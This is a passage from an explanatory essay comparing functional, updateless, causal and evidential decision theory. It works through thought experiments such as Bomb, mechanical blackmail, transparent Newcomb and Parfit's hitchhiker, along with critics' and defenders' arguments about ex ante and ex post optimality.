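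Demski thinks UDT illustrates the idea more clearly than FDT, which Levinstein and Soares describe as a generalisation of UDT. A follower of UDT finds the policy π* that maximises V. When she observes *o*, she does π*(*o*), whatever she has learned from *o* about the other terms in the sum. No policy can have a higher expected utility under her prior, because she chooses π* for having the highest. The definition "may seem trivial", as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* puts it, but it distinguishes UDT from CDT and EDT, whose followers choose the best act by the beliefs they hold after observing.

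UDT did not have this property at first. In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program that receives its memories and observations as input. It computes what would follow from each output it could return for that input, without discarding the worlds that the input rules out. Because it optimises each output separately, it can miss the best policy, as can the version of FDT that varies one output at a time. Dai noticed the problem and in 2010 changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy.

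*UDT1.01* describes the fault as a failure of teamwork. Versions of the agent that make different observations are like players who share a goal but take each other's moves as given, so they can settle on a combination of moves that none of them can improve alone. So the one-output version of FDT is not guaranteed by definition to be optimal either, even though it finds the best policy in transparent Newcomb. Demski accepts this and mostly does not defend the claim that FDT does better where it differs from UDT.

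The definition needs a prior, and Demski gets one by requiring anyone who poses a decision problem to have in mind a procedure for putting agents into it. That procedure supplies the probabilities. In Transparent Newcomb, it starts with a predictor examining an agent, and a full box is one possible result. On this view, describing only an agent in front of a full box leaves out part of the problem. People can still disagree about how far back the procedure should start.

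MacAskill finds it striking that this criterion doesn't appear in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Demski says they concentrated on agents who are uncertain about mathematical facts, including the output of their own decision function, and that "expected utility under the prior" is itself unclear for such agents. But Demski concedes that they should have included a simple setting in which the claim is exact. Yudkowsky and Soares end by saying that they don't yet know, formally, what optimality consists in. Demski's definition is therefore a way of making their claim precise, rather than something they had already established.

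### Can a theory win by its own definition?

Yudkowsky and Soares turn to utility because they want a measure that doesn't assume any of the three theories. Causal decision theorists often appeal to dominance. One act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse when everything else is held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one if "everything else" includes what is in box B. If we hold fixed the link between the choice and the prediction, taking both boxes makes the agent worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between them.

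MacAskill says much the same about expected utility. A causal decision theorist believes that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and an evidential decision theorist believes the same about not smoking when there might be a lesion. They disagree about how to calculate the quantity, so neither will accept the other's total as the score. (MacAskill's text has the evidential decision theorist smoking, which is evidently a slip.)

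Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend this worry to rationality in general. They argue that "winning" offers little guidance without substantive principles about what to believe and what counts as good performance. One reader of *Winning isn't enough* argued that a precise definition of winning already contains a decision theory, so appealing to winning begs the question. Another defended the word for Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that an agent's behaviour influences whether she ever gets to make the choice. Carl can accept this influence and still deny that it matters once the agent has seen the box.

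Demski grants that CDT and EDT are each optimal by their own standards, but denies that the three theories are equally good. Followers of CDT and EDT would often pick FDT if asked which procedure to use on later problems, while followers of FDT would stick with it. This isn't true merely by definition, and it gives Carl a reason to want to be like Fiona. Whether he also has a reason to act like her once the box is open is a question about commitment.

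UDT wins by definition, but its optimality may still be useful to know. It guarantees that no other policy does better under the same prior, and it lets us work out what followers of other theories give up, which is nothing in the umbrella case and $979,010 in transparent Newcomb. It doesn't show that V is the right standard for an act after the observation, just as a planner that always returns the shortest route doesn't show whether you should have asked for the quickest one. It doesn't guarantee more money either, because a follower of UDT with a badly mistaken prior can be ruined by the policy that is best under that prior.

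The definition also doesn't provide a usable method. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two acts and sees one of two possible observations after each choice but the last. She could face 1,023 different histories, so she has 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* points out that a naive search has to assess every policy, and that the definition also assumes an enormous amount of information about how the world responds to each one. This supports MacAskill's point that nobody could live by such a calculation. But Demski can reply that UDT, understood this way, is also a standard. It judges an output given an input, as CDT judges an act, and an agent may meet that standard without doing the calculation.

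*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, treats the puzzles as raising a consideration from outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. This avoids the dispute over utility, because someone could leave the $1,000 without claiming that maximising utility requires it.

### The sandwich

MacAskill also argues that FDT doesn't do well by Demski's criterion, and that the criterion gives absurd advice. Suppose you have to choose between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice according to the prior, and that FDT would recommend it, even though you should obviously have the hummus.

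Demski replies that the best policy under the prior is to taste both sandwiches and take the one you prefer. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose your prior probability of preferring avocado is 0.7, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 to you and the other 4. Choosing avocado without tasting has an expected value of 8.2, while tasting both first lets you get 10.

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
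|---|---|
| Take whichever you turn out to prefer | 10 |
| Take avocado whatever you taste | 8.2 |
| Take hummus whatever you taste | 5.8 |
| Take whichever you turn out not to prefer | 4 |

MacAskill's avocado-eater is following the second row. By the prior, avocado is the better choice only if you must decide without using what you learned from tasting. If your policy can respond to the tasting, eating hummus after learning that you prefer it adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the total, whereas eating avocado would add only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The low prior probability multiplies both values by 0.3, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

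Dai had made a similar point in 2009 with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came up. She never explicitly updates her beliefs, but the best function from past draws to predictions gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball she should therefore say 4/9, as someone using Bayes' rule would.

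So an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. The sandwich objection fails because the criterion uses the prior to rank policies, not individual acts. MacAskill's example has no predictor, as one commenter noted, and the ex ante and ex post answers are the same. They could differ if we added one. Suppose a rich host gives $1,000 to any guest who, she predicts, would eat the avocado even after finding that he prefers hummus. A guest who cares enough about the money would have higher expected utility under the prior if he planned to eat the avocado even if he prefers hummus. Demski's reply doesn't make that choice any easier to defend to a guest who has just tasted both and prefers the hummus.

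### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take a harder test from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that sends the agent a letter, then publishes the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

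Followers of CDT or EDT pay if they get the letter, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A perfect predictor foresees this and blackmails them, so each loses $1,000. Followers of FDT would refuse to pay. The predictor foresees that too and doesn't blackmail them, so they lose nothing. As in transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects what she observes, but here the best policy works by making it rare for her to get the letter.

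Now suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, but always recognises a payer. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000*e*, while a policy of paying has a certain loss of $1,000. Refusing is better ex ante if *e* is below 0.1 per cent.

| Chance of wrongly blackmailing a refuser | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
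| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equal |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly report that an FDT agent refuses in the 0.09 per cent case. They then write that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011 per cent, which doesn't fit their own calculation. A lower error rate makes refusing safer, and at 0.011 per cent refusing costs only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11 per cent. If the blackmailer also overlooks payers at the same rate *e*, the threshold falls only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.0999 per cent.

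A mistaken letter affects the agent the same way whether it comes from a bad forecast or from a blackmailer who never made a forecast. If more than one blackmailer in 1,000 runs the program on everybody, and the rest predict perfectly, paying is the better policy. The claim that refusers get more utility therefore depends on the agent's prior over the blackmailers she might meet.

At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, the ex ante advantage of refusing is only $100, while refusing after the letter has arrived costs $999,000 more than paying. Out of a million refusers, about 900 get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. A million payers all get one and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. The refusers as a group are $100 million better off, but every refuser who gets a letter does far worse than any payer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. Their agent refuses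 even after receiving the letter, knowing that the blackmailer made a mistake that is about to cost her $1,000,000.

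## Why do critics judge the act after the observation?

An FDT agent who gets a mistaken blackmail letter refuses to pay, knowing that she will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend her by pointing to all the refusers who never got a letter. Critics think those people are irrelevant, because nothing she does now can make her one of them.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns this thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of coping with uncertainty, so an agent who faces none doesn't need it to decide. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle.

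The principle is ex post because it applies to what the agent knows when she acts, however she came to know it. Fiona breaks it in transparent Newcomb when she takes $1,000,000, even though she can see that taking both boxes would give her $1,001,000. She would also break it by paying the driver after reaching the city.

A careful reasoner may never be completely certain of anything about the world, and then the principle would never apply. MacAskill answers that an agent gives a probability of 1 to whatever she counts as evidence, and that he could also restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain. Suppose an agent can pay $100 to avoid a box that she thinks contains a bomb, and that setting off the bomb would be as bad for her as losing $10 million. Paying is better if the probability of a bomb is above 1 in 100,000, and she should be far more confident than that after seeing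 a bomb inside.

One commenter on the essay replied that Guaranteed Payoffs just assumes CDT. But followers of EDT obey the principle in these cases too, since they also take both boxes once they can see the million. Other commenters had a better reply, that obeying the principle puts an agent at a disadvantage. If people know that she obeys it, she can't make them a credible promise, because she will have no reason to keep it once she has what she wanted. She also misses out on good bets. One commenter imagines a predictor who offers two dollars to one on a fair coin, but pays only those who would pay if they lost. Being willing to pay earns an average of 50 cents a toss, which an agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs never gets. These disadvantages are real, but they arise because other people foresee what she will do, so they count against her policy before the coin lands without giving her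 a reason to pay after she has lost.

Abram Demski, who defines "more utility" using the prior, accepts a version of Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who has no uncertainty even under her prior should take the act with the highest payoff. So the two sides agree about an agent who was certain all along, but disagree about whether the same principle applies to one who became certain only by looking.

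### Bomb

MacAskill's main example is a case called Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to choose Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. Her note tells the agent that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

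The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again. She therefore has no reputation to protect and nobody to keep her word to.

Suppose that the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, and that she would take Left, which is free, if it were empty. Let L be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, there will be a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, so her expected loss is L × 10⁻²⁴. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, there will almost certainly be one, and she will pay $100. The policy of taking Left is therefore better whenever L is less than about 10²⁶ dollars. The same figure, $100 trillion trillion, appears in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, where Heighn, a defender of FDT, concludes that Left is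 correct for anyone who values her life at less than that.

That covers nearly everyone who would put a finite price on their own life, since 10²⁶ dollars is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If burning were as bad as losing $10 billion, the policy of taking Left would have an expected loss of a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. But once the agent has seen the bomb, she can either take Right, pay $100 and live, or take Left and die. Followers of FDT take Left, while followers of CDT and EDT take Right.

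Bomb is a harder case for FDT than transparent Newcomb. When Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind, she has a million dollars in front of her that she probably owes to her policy. An agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb has gained nothing from her policy. The policy benefits agents who find Left empty, and those who follow it see a bomb only in the few cases where the predictor has made a mistake.

Some defenders object to the size of the stakes. One commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter says most people would refuse to press it, so their dislike of taking Left may have little to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $50 on average and the policy of taking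 Right costs $95. Once the agent sees that the fine is in the box, Left costs $1,000 and Right costs $100. Some people who would never choose to burn might be willing to pay the fine. Taking Left still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

### What did the predictor's simulation see?

Several readers of MacAskill's essay noticed that FDT's advice depends on what the simulated agent saw, which he doesn't explain. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, because an empty box is free. An agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the forecast, so a policy of taking Left when she sees a bomb gains her nothing, even before she looks. A follower of FDT therefore takes Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the predictor was forecasting her response to the bomb,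 and the earlier calculation applies.

| What the agent would do on seeing a bomb | Expected loss if the simulation saw a bomb | Expected loss if the simulation saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | L × 10⁻²⁴ | L × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | almost exactly $100 | $100 × 10⁻²⁴ |

In the last column, taking Right is better as long as burning is worse than losing $100.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of FDT from July 2026, points out that the note is also a problem, because if the predictor wrote it before running her simulation, she couldn't have known whether it would be true. The note can tell the agent something only if its presence depends on the forecast. The story would work if, for example, the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to the note and the bomb together, and left both only if the agent would take Right.

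Elias Schmied repairs the example in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* by stating outright that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. A follower of FDT then takes Left and burns. So readers were right that the original story was incomplete, but completing it doesn't rescue FDT, because the critic can simply choose the version in which its followers burn. (Some readers add that the agent can't rule out being the simulation herself, but that is an argument about what she should believe after looking.)

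### Schwarz's test

Schwarz makes the same objection with a blackmailer. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of your options.

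One reader correctly objected that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible blackmailer who is accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and there clearly could be one.

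Schwarz and another reader also worked out a version in which nobody loses much. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out that FDT would advise him to return the $9, and that this amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise, she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than $10. But he already has the $20 and can keep it all. The example has no bomb, million dollars or tiny probabilities, so the objection to FDT doesn't depend on them.

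Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he denies that we should judge a decision theory this way. He thinks it would be somewhat better to try both theories on many different problems and see whose followers get more, "no matter how these problems came about". We can apply this test by putting a follower of each theory into the same situations, after the observation.

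| Situation | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a million in box B | gets $1,001,000 | gets $1,000,000 |
| Sees that box B is empty | gets $1,000 | gets $1,000 |
| Has reached the city and can pay the driver | loses nothing | loses $1,000 |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | loses nothing | loses $100 |
| Has received Schwarz's blackmail demand | loses $1 | is ruined |
| Sees the bomb in Left | loses $100 | burns to death |

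The follower of CDT can't do worse. Once we fix the situation and tell the agent everything about it, the best possible result is the highest available payoff, and she always takes it. This is no more surprising than UDT doing best when we rank policies by the prior. Schwarz writes that he can't prove that his test is the more adequate one, and that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

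The test usefully separates how well an agent chooses from how good her options were, as an exam does by giving every student the same questions. But it counts the last row of the table as much as the first, although an FDT agent would see the bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. It also requires us to specify what is part of a problem before we compare results. In the original Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better if the contents of box B are part of the problem, since we then compare agents who face the same contents. If the problem includes only what the agent knows, the predictor fills the boxes differently for different agents, and one-boxers do better.

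A reader of Schwarz's post suggested comparing decision theories with unit tests, the short automatic checks that programmers run on their code. We would write each thought experiment as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and the best theory would be the one whose strategies always score highest. Schwarz replied that somebody would still have to decide what counts as passing. A program for Bomb could start when the predictor runs her simulation or when the agent sees the bomb, and the highest-scoring strategy would depend on the starting point.

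### How did the agent get there?

Demski thinks the program has to start earlier. By his rule, a decision problem includes the procedure that puts agents into it, and he argues that MacAskill has already described one. The failure rate of one in a trillion trillion covers all the cases in which the predictor is right, so it brings in possibilities other than the one the agent sees. If the problem had no predictor, only a choice between burning and paying $100, a follower of FDT would pay. Followers of FDT see this as a very different problem from the original, while followers of CDT and EDT treat the two as the same.

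Demski puts the difference in terms of game theory. Game theorists often require a strategy to be "subgame-optimal", meaning best from every point in the game onwards, including points the player is very unlikely to reach. Taking Left fails this requirement at the point where the agent sees the bomb. UDT requires only that the strategy be best from the start.

He also compares the critic to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter uses the example of passengers on a plane that crashes, whom nobby would call foolish for boarding it. Both comparisons show that a good choice can turn out badly, but the gambler and the passengers have already made their choices, while the agent in Bomb still has to make hers. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane is going to crash and boards it anyway. A defender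 can answer that an agent willing to turn back would almost certainly have been charged $100 in Bomb, because the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true, but the charge is again a cost of the policy, and an agent who can see the bomb can no longer avoid it.

In the debate with Omnizoid, Heighn says that the agent makes her decision twice, first in the predictor's head and then in her own, and that Guaranteed Payoffs should apply to the first decision. But the predictor hasn't decided whether to plant a bomb at that point, so the state of the world isn't settled in the way the principle requires. An agent also has to accept subjunctive dependence before she will regard the simulated decision as her own, and followers of CDT don't accept it.

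Two agents could face identical boxes with identical bombs, one in MacAskill's story and the other in a case where somebody puts a bomb in Left for everyone. Both know exactly what will happen if they take either box, and their choice will affect nothing else. According to FDT, the first should take Left and burn, while the second should take Right and pay $100. Schwarz thinks the events leading up to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice is right, so he would advise both to pay. Demski's rule explains why FDT treats the two differently, and he says he mainly wants to show that there is a coherent sense in which FDT does the optimal thing. Someone who thinks the agents' histories no longer matter can accept that this sense is coherent and still reject it.

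The procedure also has to include the chance that the story is false. Suppose the first agent initially assigns a probability of one in a billion to there being no accurate predictor and everybody getting a bomb. If L is the loss from burning, a policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about L × 10⁻⁹, so it is better than paying $100 only if burning is no worse than losing $100 billion. If the probability is one in a million, the limit falls to $100 million. A real follower of FDT could therefore easily have good reason to take Right. Schmied agrees that anyone who saw such a bomb in real life should rethink her assumptions, but he points out that a thought experiment fixes what the agent believes. Ordinary doubt therefore makes FDT's advice less dangerous in practice but doesn't weaken MacAskill's objection to the theory.

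### Can an FDT agent be in this situation at all?

A reader of Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that the cases in which FDT agents do badly are logically impossible. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never blackmails anyone who would refuse to pay, so anyone who gets the letter can be certain that they will not refuse. A story in which an FDT agent gets the letter and refuses is therefore contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the agent should pay and that the agent shouldn't.

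Demski cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) for the idea behind this reply. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares did their work on FDT.) On this view, an agent deciding what to do looks for the choice that makes the bad outcomes impossible. If the agent faces a perfect blackmailer, deciding to refuse makes it impossible for her to receive a letter, so she has done as well as anyone could.

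The reply works only if the predictor is perfect, but MacAskill's fails once in a trillion trillion times, and Schwarz says that all his cases involve predictors who can make mistakes. An FDT agent can therefore face the bomb, however unlikely that is. The 2019 commenter anticipated this and answered that FDT still does better overall, because the situations in which it does worse are less likely than those in which it does better. This repeats the ex ante comparison, which Schwarz had already accepted as a fact and rejected as a test. Even with a perfect predictor, the reply shows only that no FDT agent ever burns, not that burning would be the right choice if it could happen.

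A LessWrong commenter called dxu offers a version of the argument for fallible predictors. According to dxu, nothing in Schwarz's story guarantees that the person being blackmailed is the real you rather than a hypothetical you whom the blackmailer is considering, and if you refuse, you are very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He is right about the case he described, in which the blackmailer has made a mistake and the demand has really arrived. Both sides already accept dxu's point that a refuser will rarely be in that case.

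A correspondent quoted in the MIRI post hopes the dispute will disappear once somebody specifies the problems properly. On this view, nobody's decision theory is wrong, and FDT is a way of writing down problems with very good predictors so that standard methods give the right answer. Bomb is a counterexample, because Schmied's version specifies what the predictor forecasts, how often she fails and what the agent can see, and people still disagree about which box to take.

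### The exchange in 2026

The argument resumed in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post again uses Bomb and judges the act after the observation for the same reason, that the agent has no uncertainty left about the world. Defenders had called it unfair to say she burns "for no benefit", since she benefits from having a decision procedure that takes Left. Bentham's Bulldog replies that by the time she acts, she knows that no benefits will follow. The post also uses the argument from utility against FDT, arguing that among people actually facing the bomb, followers of CDT and EDT end up with more.

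*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that FDT wins on fair problems in which the agent has accurate beliefs about her situation. Its main practical example is Parfit's hitchhiker, and it doesn't discuss Bomb. One commenter is baffled that anyone who wants to survive the desert could prefer a procedure that would leave her there. Another suggests that CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT are about which procedure is most rational across all situations.

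In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's critic writes that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational. A commenter suggests dropping the word "rational" and asking what real-world effects the critic wants. That is a reasonable challenge to somebody choosing a policy, but once an agent has seen the bomb, the most important effect is whether she burns, and she can prevent that by paying $100.

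*Pragmatic FDT* sums up the disagreement as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" can settle who is right. It tries to make the policy more appealing by comparing Bomb to ransomware. A criminal who can predict which companies will pay has no reason to attack the others, so a company does well to be one that refuses, even if the criminal occasionally attacks it by mistake. The comparison shows why refusing can be a good policy, but a real company that has been attacked also has future attackers to think about. MacAskill excluded that kind of reason from Bomb by making his agent the last person in the universe.

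Bentham's Bulldog has a second case, closer to the hitchhiker's. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9 per cent accurate wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. You wake up, and the thirty years pass. Cutting off your leg is the better policy unless losing it would cancel about 99.9 per cent of the value of waking up. Like the hitchhiker in the city, you are probably alive and awake because of what you were willing to do, and you have already received the whole benefit. But nobody gains from the loss of your leg, whereas the driver receives $1,000 and has a claim on your gratitude. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that Bentham's Bulldog would probably pay the driver, but for reasons that CDT doesn't capture well. Most of those reasons are absent in the leg case. Anyone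 who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because it is the better policy must also recommend cutting off the leg, so someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs a different reason for paying.

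## Is it fair to compare agents who face different options?

Fiona and Carl usually see different boxes, so when functional decision theorists point out that their agents get more utility, they are mostly comparing people who had different options. Causal decision theorists have objected to such comparisons since the 1970s, when the argument was about Newcomb's original problem.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

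David Lewis, who thought that one should take both boxes, reported in 1981 that one-boxers taunted people like him with this question. Weatherson quotes a recent version of the argument behind it from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
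4. So CDT recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers get more, but deny that this makes their choice rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that we can't complete the argument by adding that a rational agent maximises her expected return. That return is what people who choose the act get on average, which is what EDT tells us to maximise. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

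The classic answer, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave in 1978 and Lewis endorsed, is that the predictor rewards people in advance if she expects them to choose irrationally. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, warns against taking this to mean that she rewards irrationality itself. She fills box B for anyone she expects to take only that box, whether or not the choice is rational. So the answer works only if one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

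Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection. They imagine a theory that always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays only people who follow that theory. We can dismiss the alphabetical theory's success because we already know it gives bad advice elsewhere, but to dismiss FDT's success in the same way, we would need some other reason to think FDT is a bad theory.

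The argument also counts against EDT when the boxes are transparent, because followers of EDT then do as badly as followers of CDT. Greene notes that somebody who would leave the $1,000 could ask followers of either theory why they aren't rich.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents this difficulty in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who have both been on a game show. In one round, each player saw two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left held $100 if the predictor expected the player to leave the $10 behind. Erica saw an empty left cup and took the $10. Another player, Fred, saw the $100, took it and left the $10. Fred went home richer, but Erica thinks he chose badly. She says they faced different choices because they had different evidence.

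Ahmed defends EDT in the same way. He says that an outcome is foreseeable, in the sense that matters, only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. An agent who sees that the box is empty can't foresee getting a million, whichever option she takes. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, replies that this amounts to judging choices by their expected payoff at the time, using ordinary conditional probabilities. That is EDT, so the argument for EDT has EDT as a premise. A functional decision theorist doesn't need this restriction, because she thinks Fred was right to leave the $10.

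### Opportunities and decisions

Wells distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they are blue. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes only the opaque box and usually gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Nobody would conclude that the blue-eyed agent chooses better, since she leaves the $1,000 in the other box every month.

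Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but that isn't evidence for CDT.

Wells still thinks that wealth can be evidence of rationality if everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and an agent can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Both groups face the same odds, so those who pay are poorer because they choose badly.

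To show that Newcomb's problem is like the case of the blue eyes, Wells supposes that the predictor scans each agent's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have. A functional decision theorist can object that this changes the problem. If the property is merely correlated with one-boxing, as the lesion is with smoking, FDT also recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if agents may not choose which decision procedure they run, they do choose how they act, and the predictor responds only to that. A causal decision theorist will answer that the agent can't change the prediction, just as she can't change the color of her eyes.

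Examples can mislead us about who is choosing badly. In *Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2020), a professor who follows CDT works in a building where each electrical outlet scans anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it gives them a shock if they touch it and a worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it and does nothing if they don't. Touching is better in both cases, so the professor touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while people who walk past are never shocked.

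In the next scene, a professor who follows EDT wants to give a visitor a painful shock, because doing so would be good evidence that the visitor did not receive twenty shocks the week before. Both professors seem absurd, but their problems have the same structure, so someone who condemns the first professor should approve of the second. Elga concludes that our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the two cases. A causal decision theorist can say that every outcome available to the first professor involved a shock, though her opponents may define "available" differently.

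### Counting the wealth an agent creates

Equalising opportunities is harder than it sounds. Gallow's Chloe first suggests asking how much a player would have won by choosing differently in the situations she can expect to face. This test favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it goes wrong in another game, where both options fail it. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door gets $20 on average and would have got $80 by opening the white one. The reverse is true for someone who always opens the white door.

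Erica's deeper objection is that the test can give two players the same opportunities only by supposing that the predictor is much worse at predicting one of them. If a player always opens the black door, the money is behind the white door 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who opened the white door in those same rounds would therefore fool the predictor 80 per cent of the time.

Chloe therefore decides to compare the wealth that players create with their choices, rather than the wealth they end up with. If the options are A and B, the wealth that A creates is

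W(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [U(A, K) − U(B, K)],

where the sum runs over the states K that the player can't causally affect, such as the opaque box being full. P(K | A) is the probability of K given that she chooses A, and U(A, K) is what A is worth in that state.

Gallow applies this to the doors, to a version of Newcomb's problem with $10,000 in the transparent box, and to a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time in both Newcomb's problem and the envelope game.

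| Choice | Average wealth held | Average wealth created |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | −$10,000 |
| Take two boxes | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Open either door | $20 | −$60 |
| Take envelope X | $10 | −$10 |
| Take envelope Y | $20 | −$70 |

Both doors are now acceptable, since both waste the same amount. But Chloe has to recommend envelope X, even though people who take Y end up with twice as much. She accepts this and says that people can predictably do worse for being rational.

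The same measure reverses the ranking of Fiona and Carl. Fiona gives up $1,000 when she sees a full box, which happens 99 per cent of the time, and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes when B is empty. On average she creates −$980, while Carl always creates $1,000. A functional decision theorist would reply that Fiona also created most of the million, since it is there because of what her decision function outputs. Chloe counts the million as something the predictor gave her, because Fiona can't causally affect it when she chooses. They would have to settle their original dispute to agree on how much wealth Fiona created.

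### Cases in which followers of EDT are poorer

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could direct the taunt at one-boxers, but concluded there wasn't one. Wells offers one in which everybody has the same opportunities. It uses the box from his coin example, which contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. After a coin toss determines the contents, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. She turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She leaves the light off if it contains the bill and she expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 not to see it.

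If the predictor is perfect, a follower of EDT who sees the light calculates these expected payoffs:

| Light | If she pays for the box | If she takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

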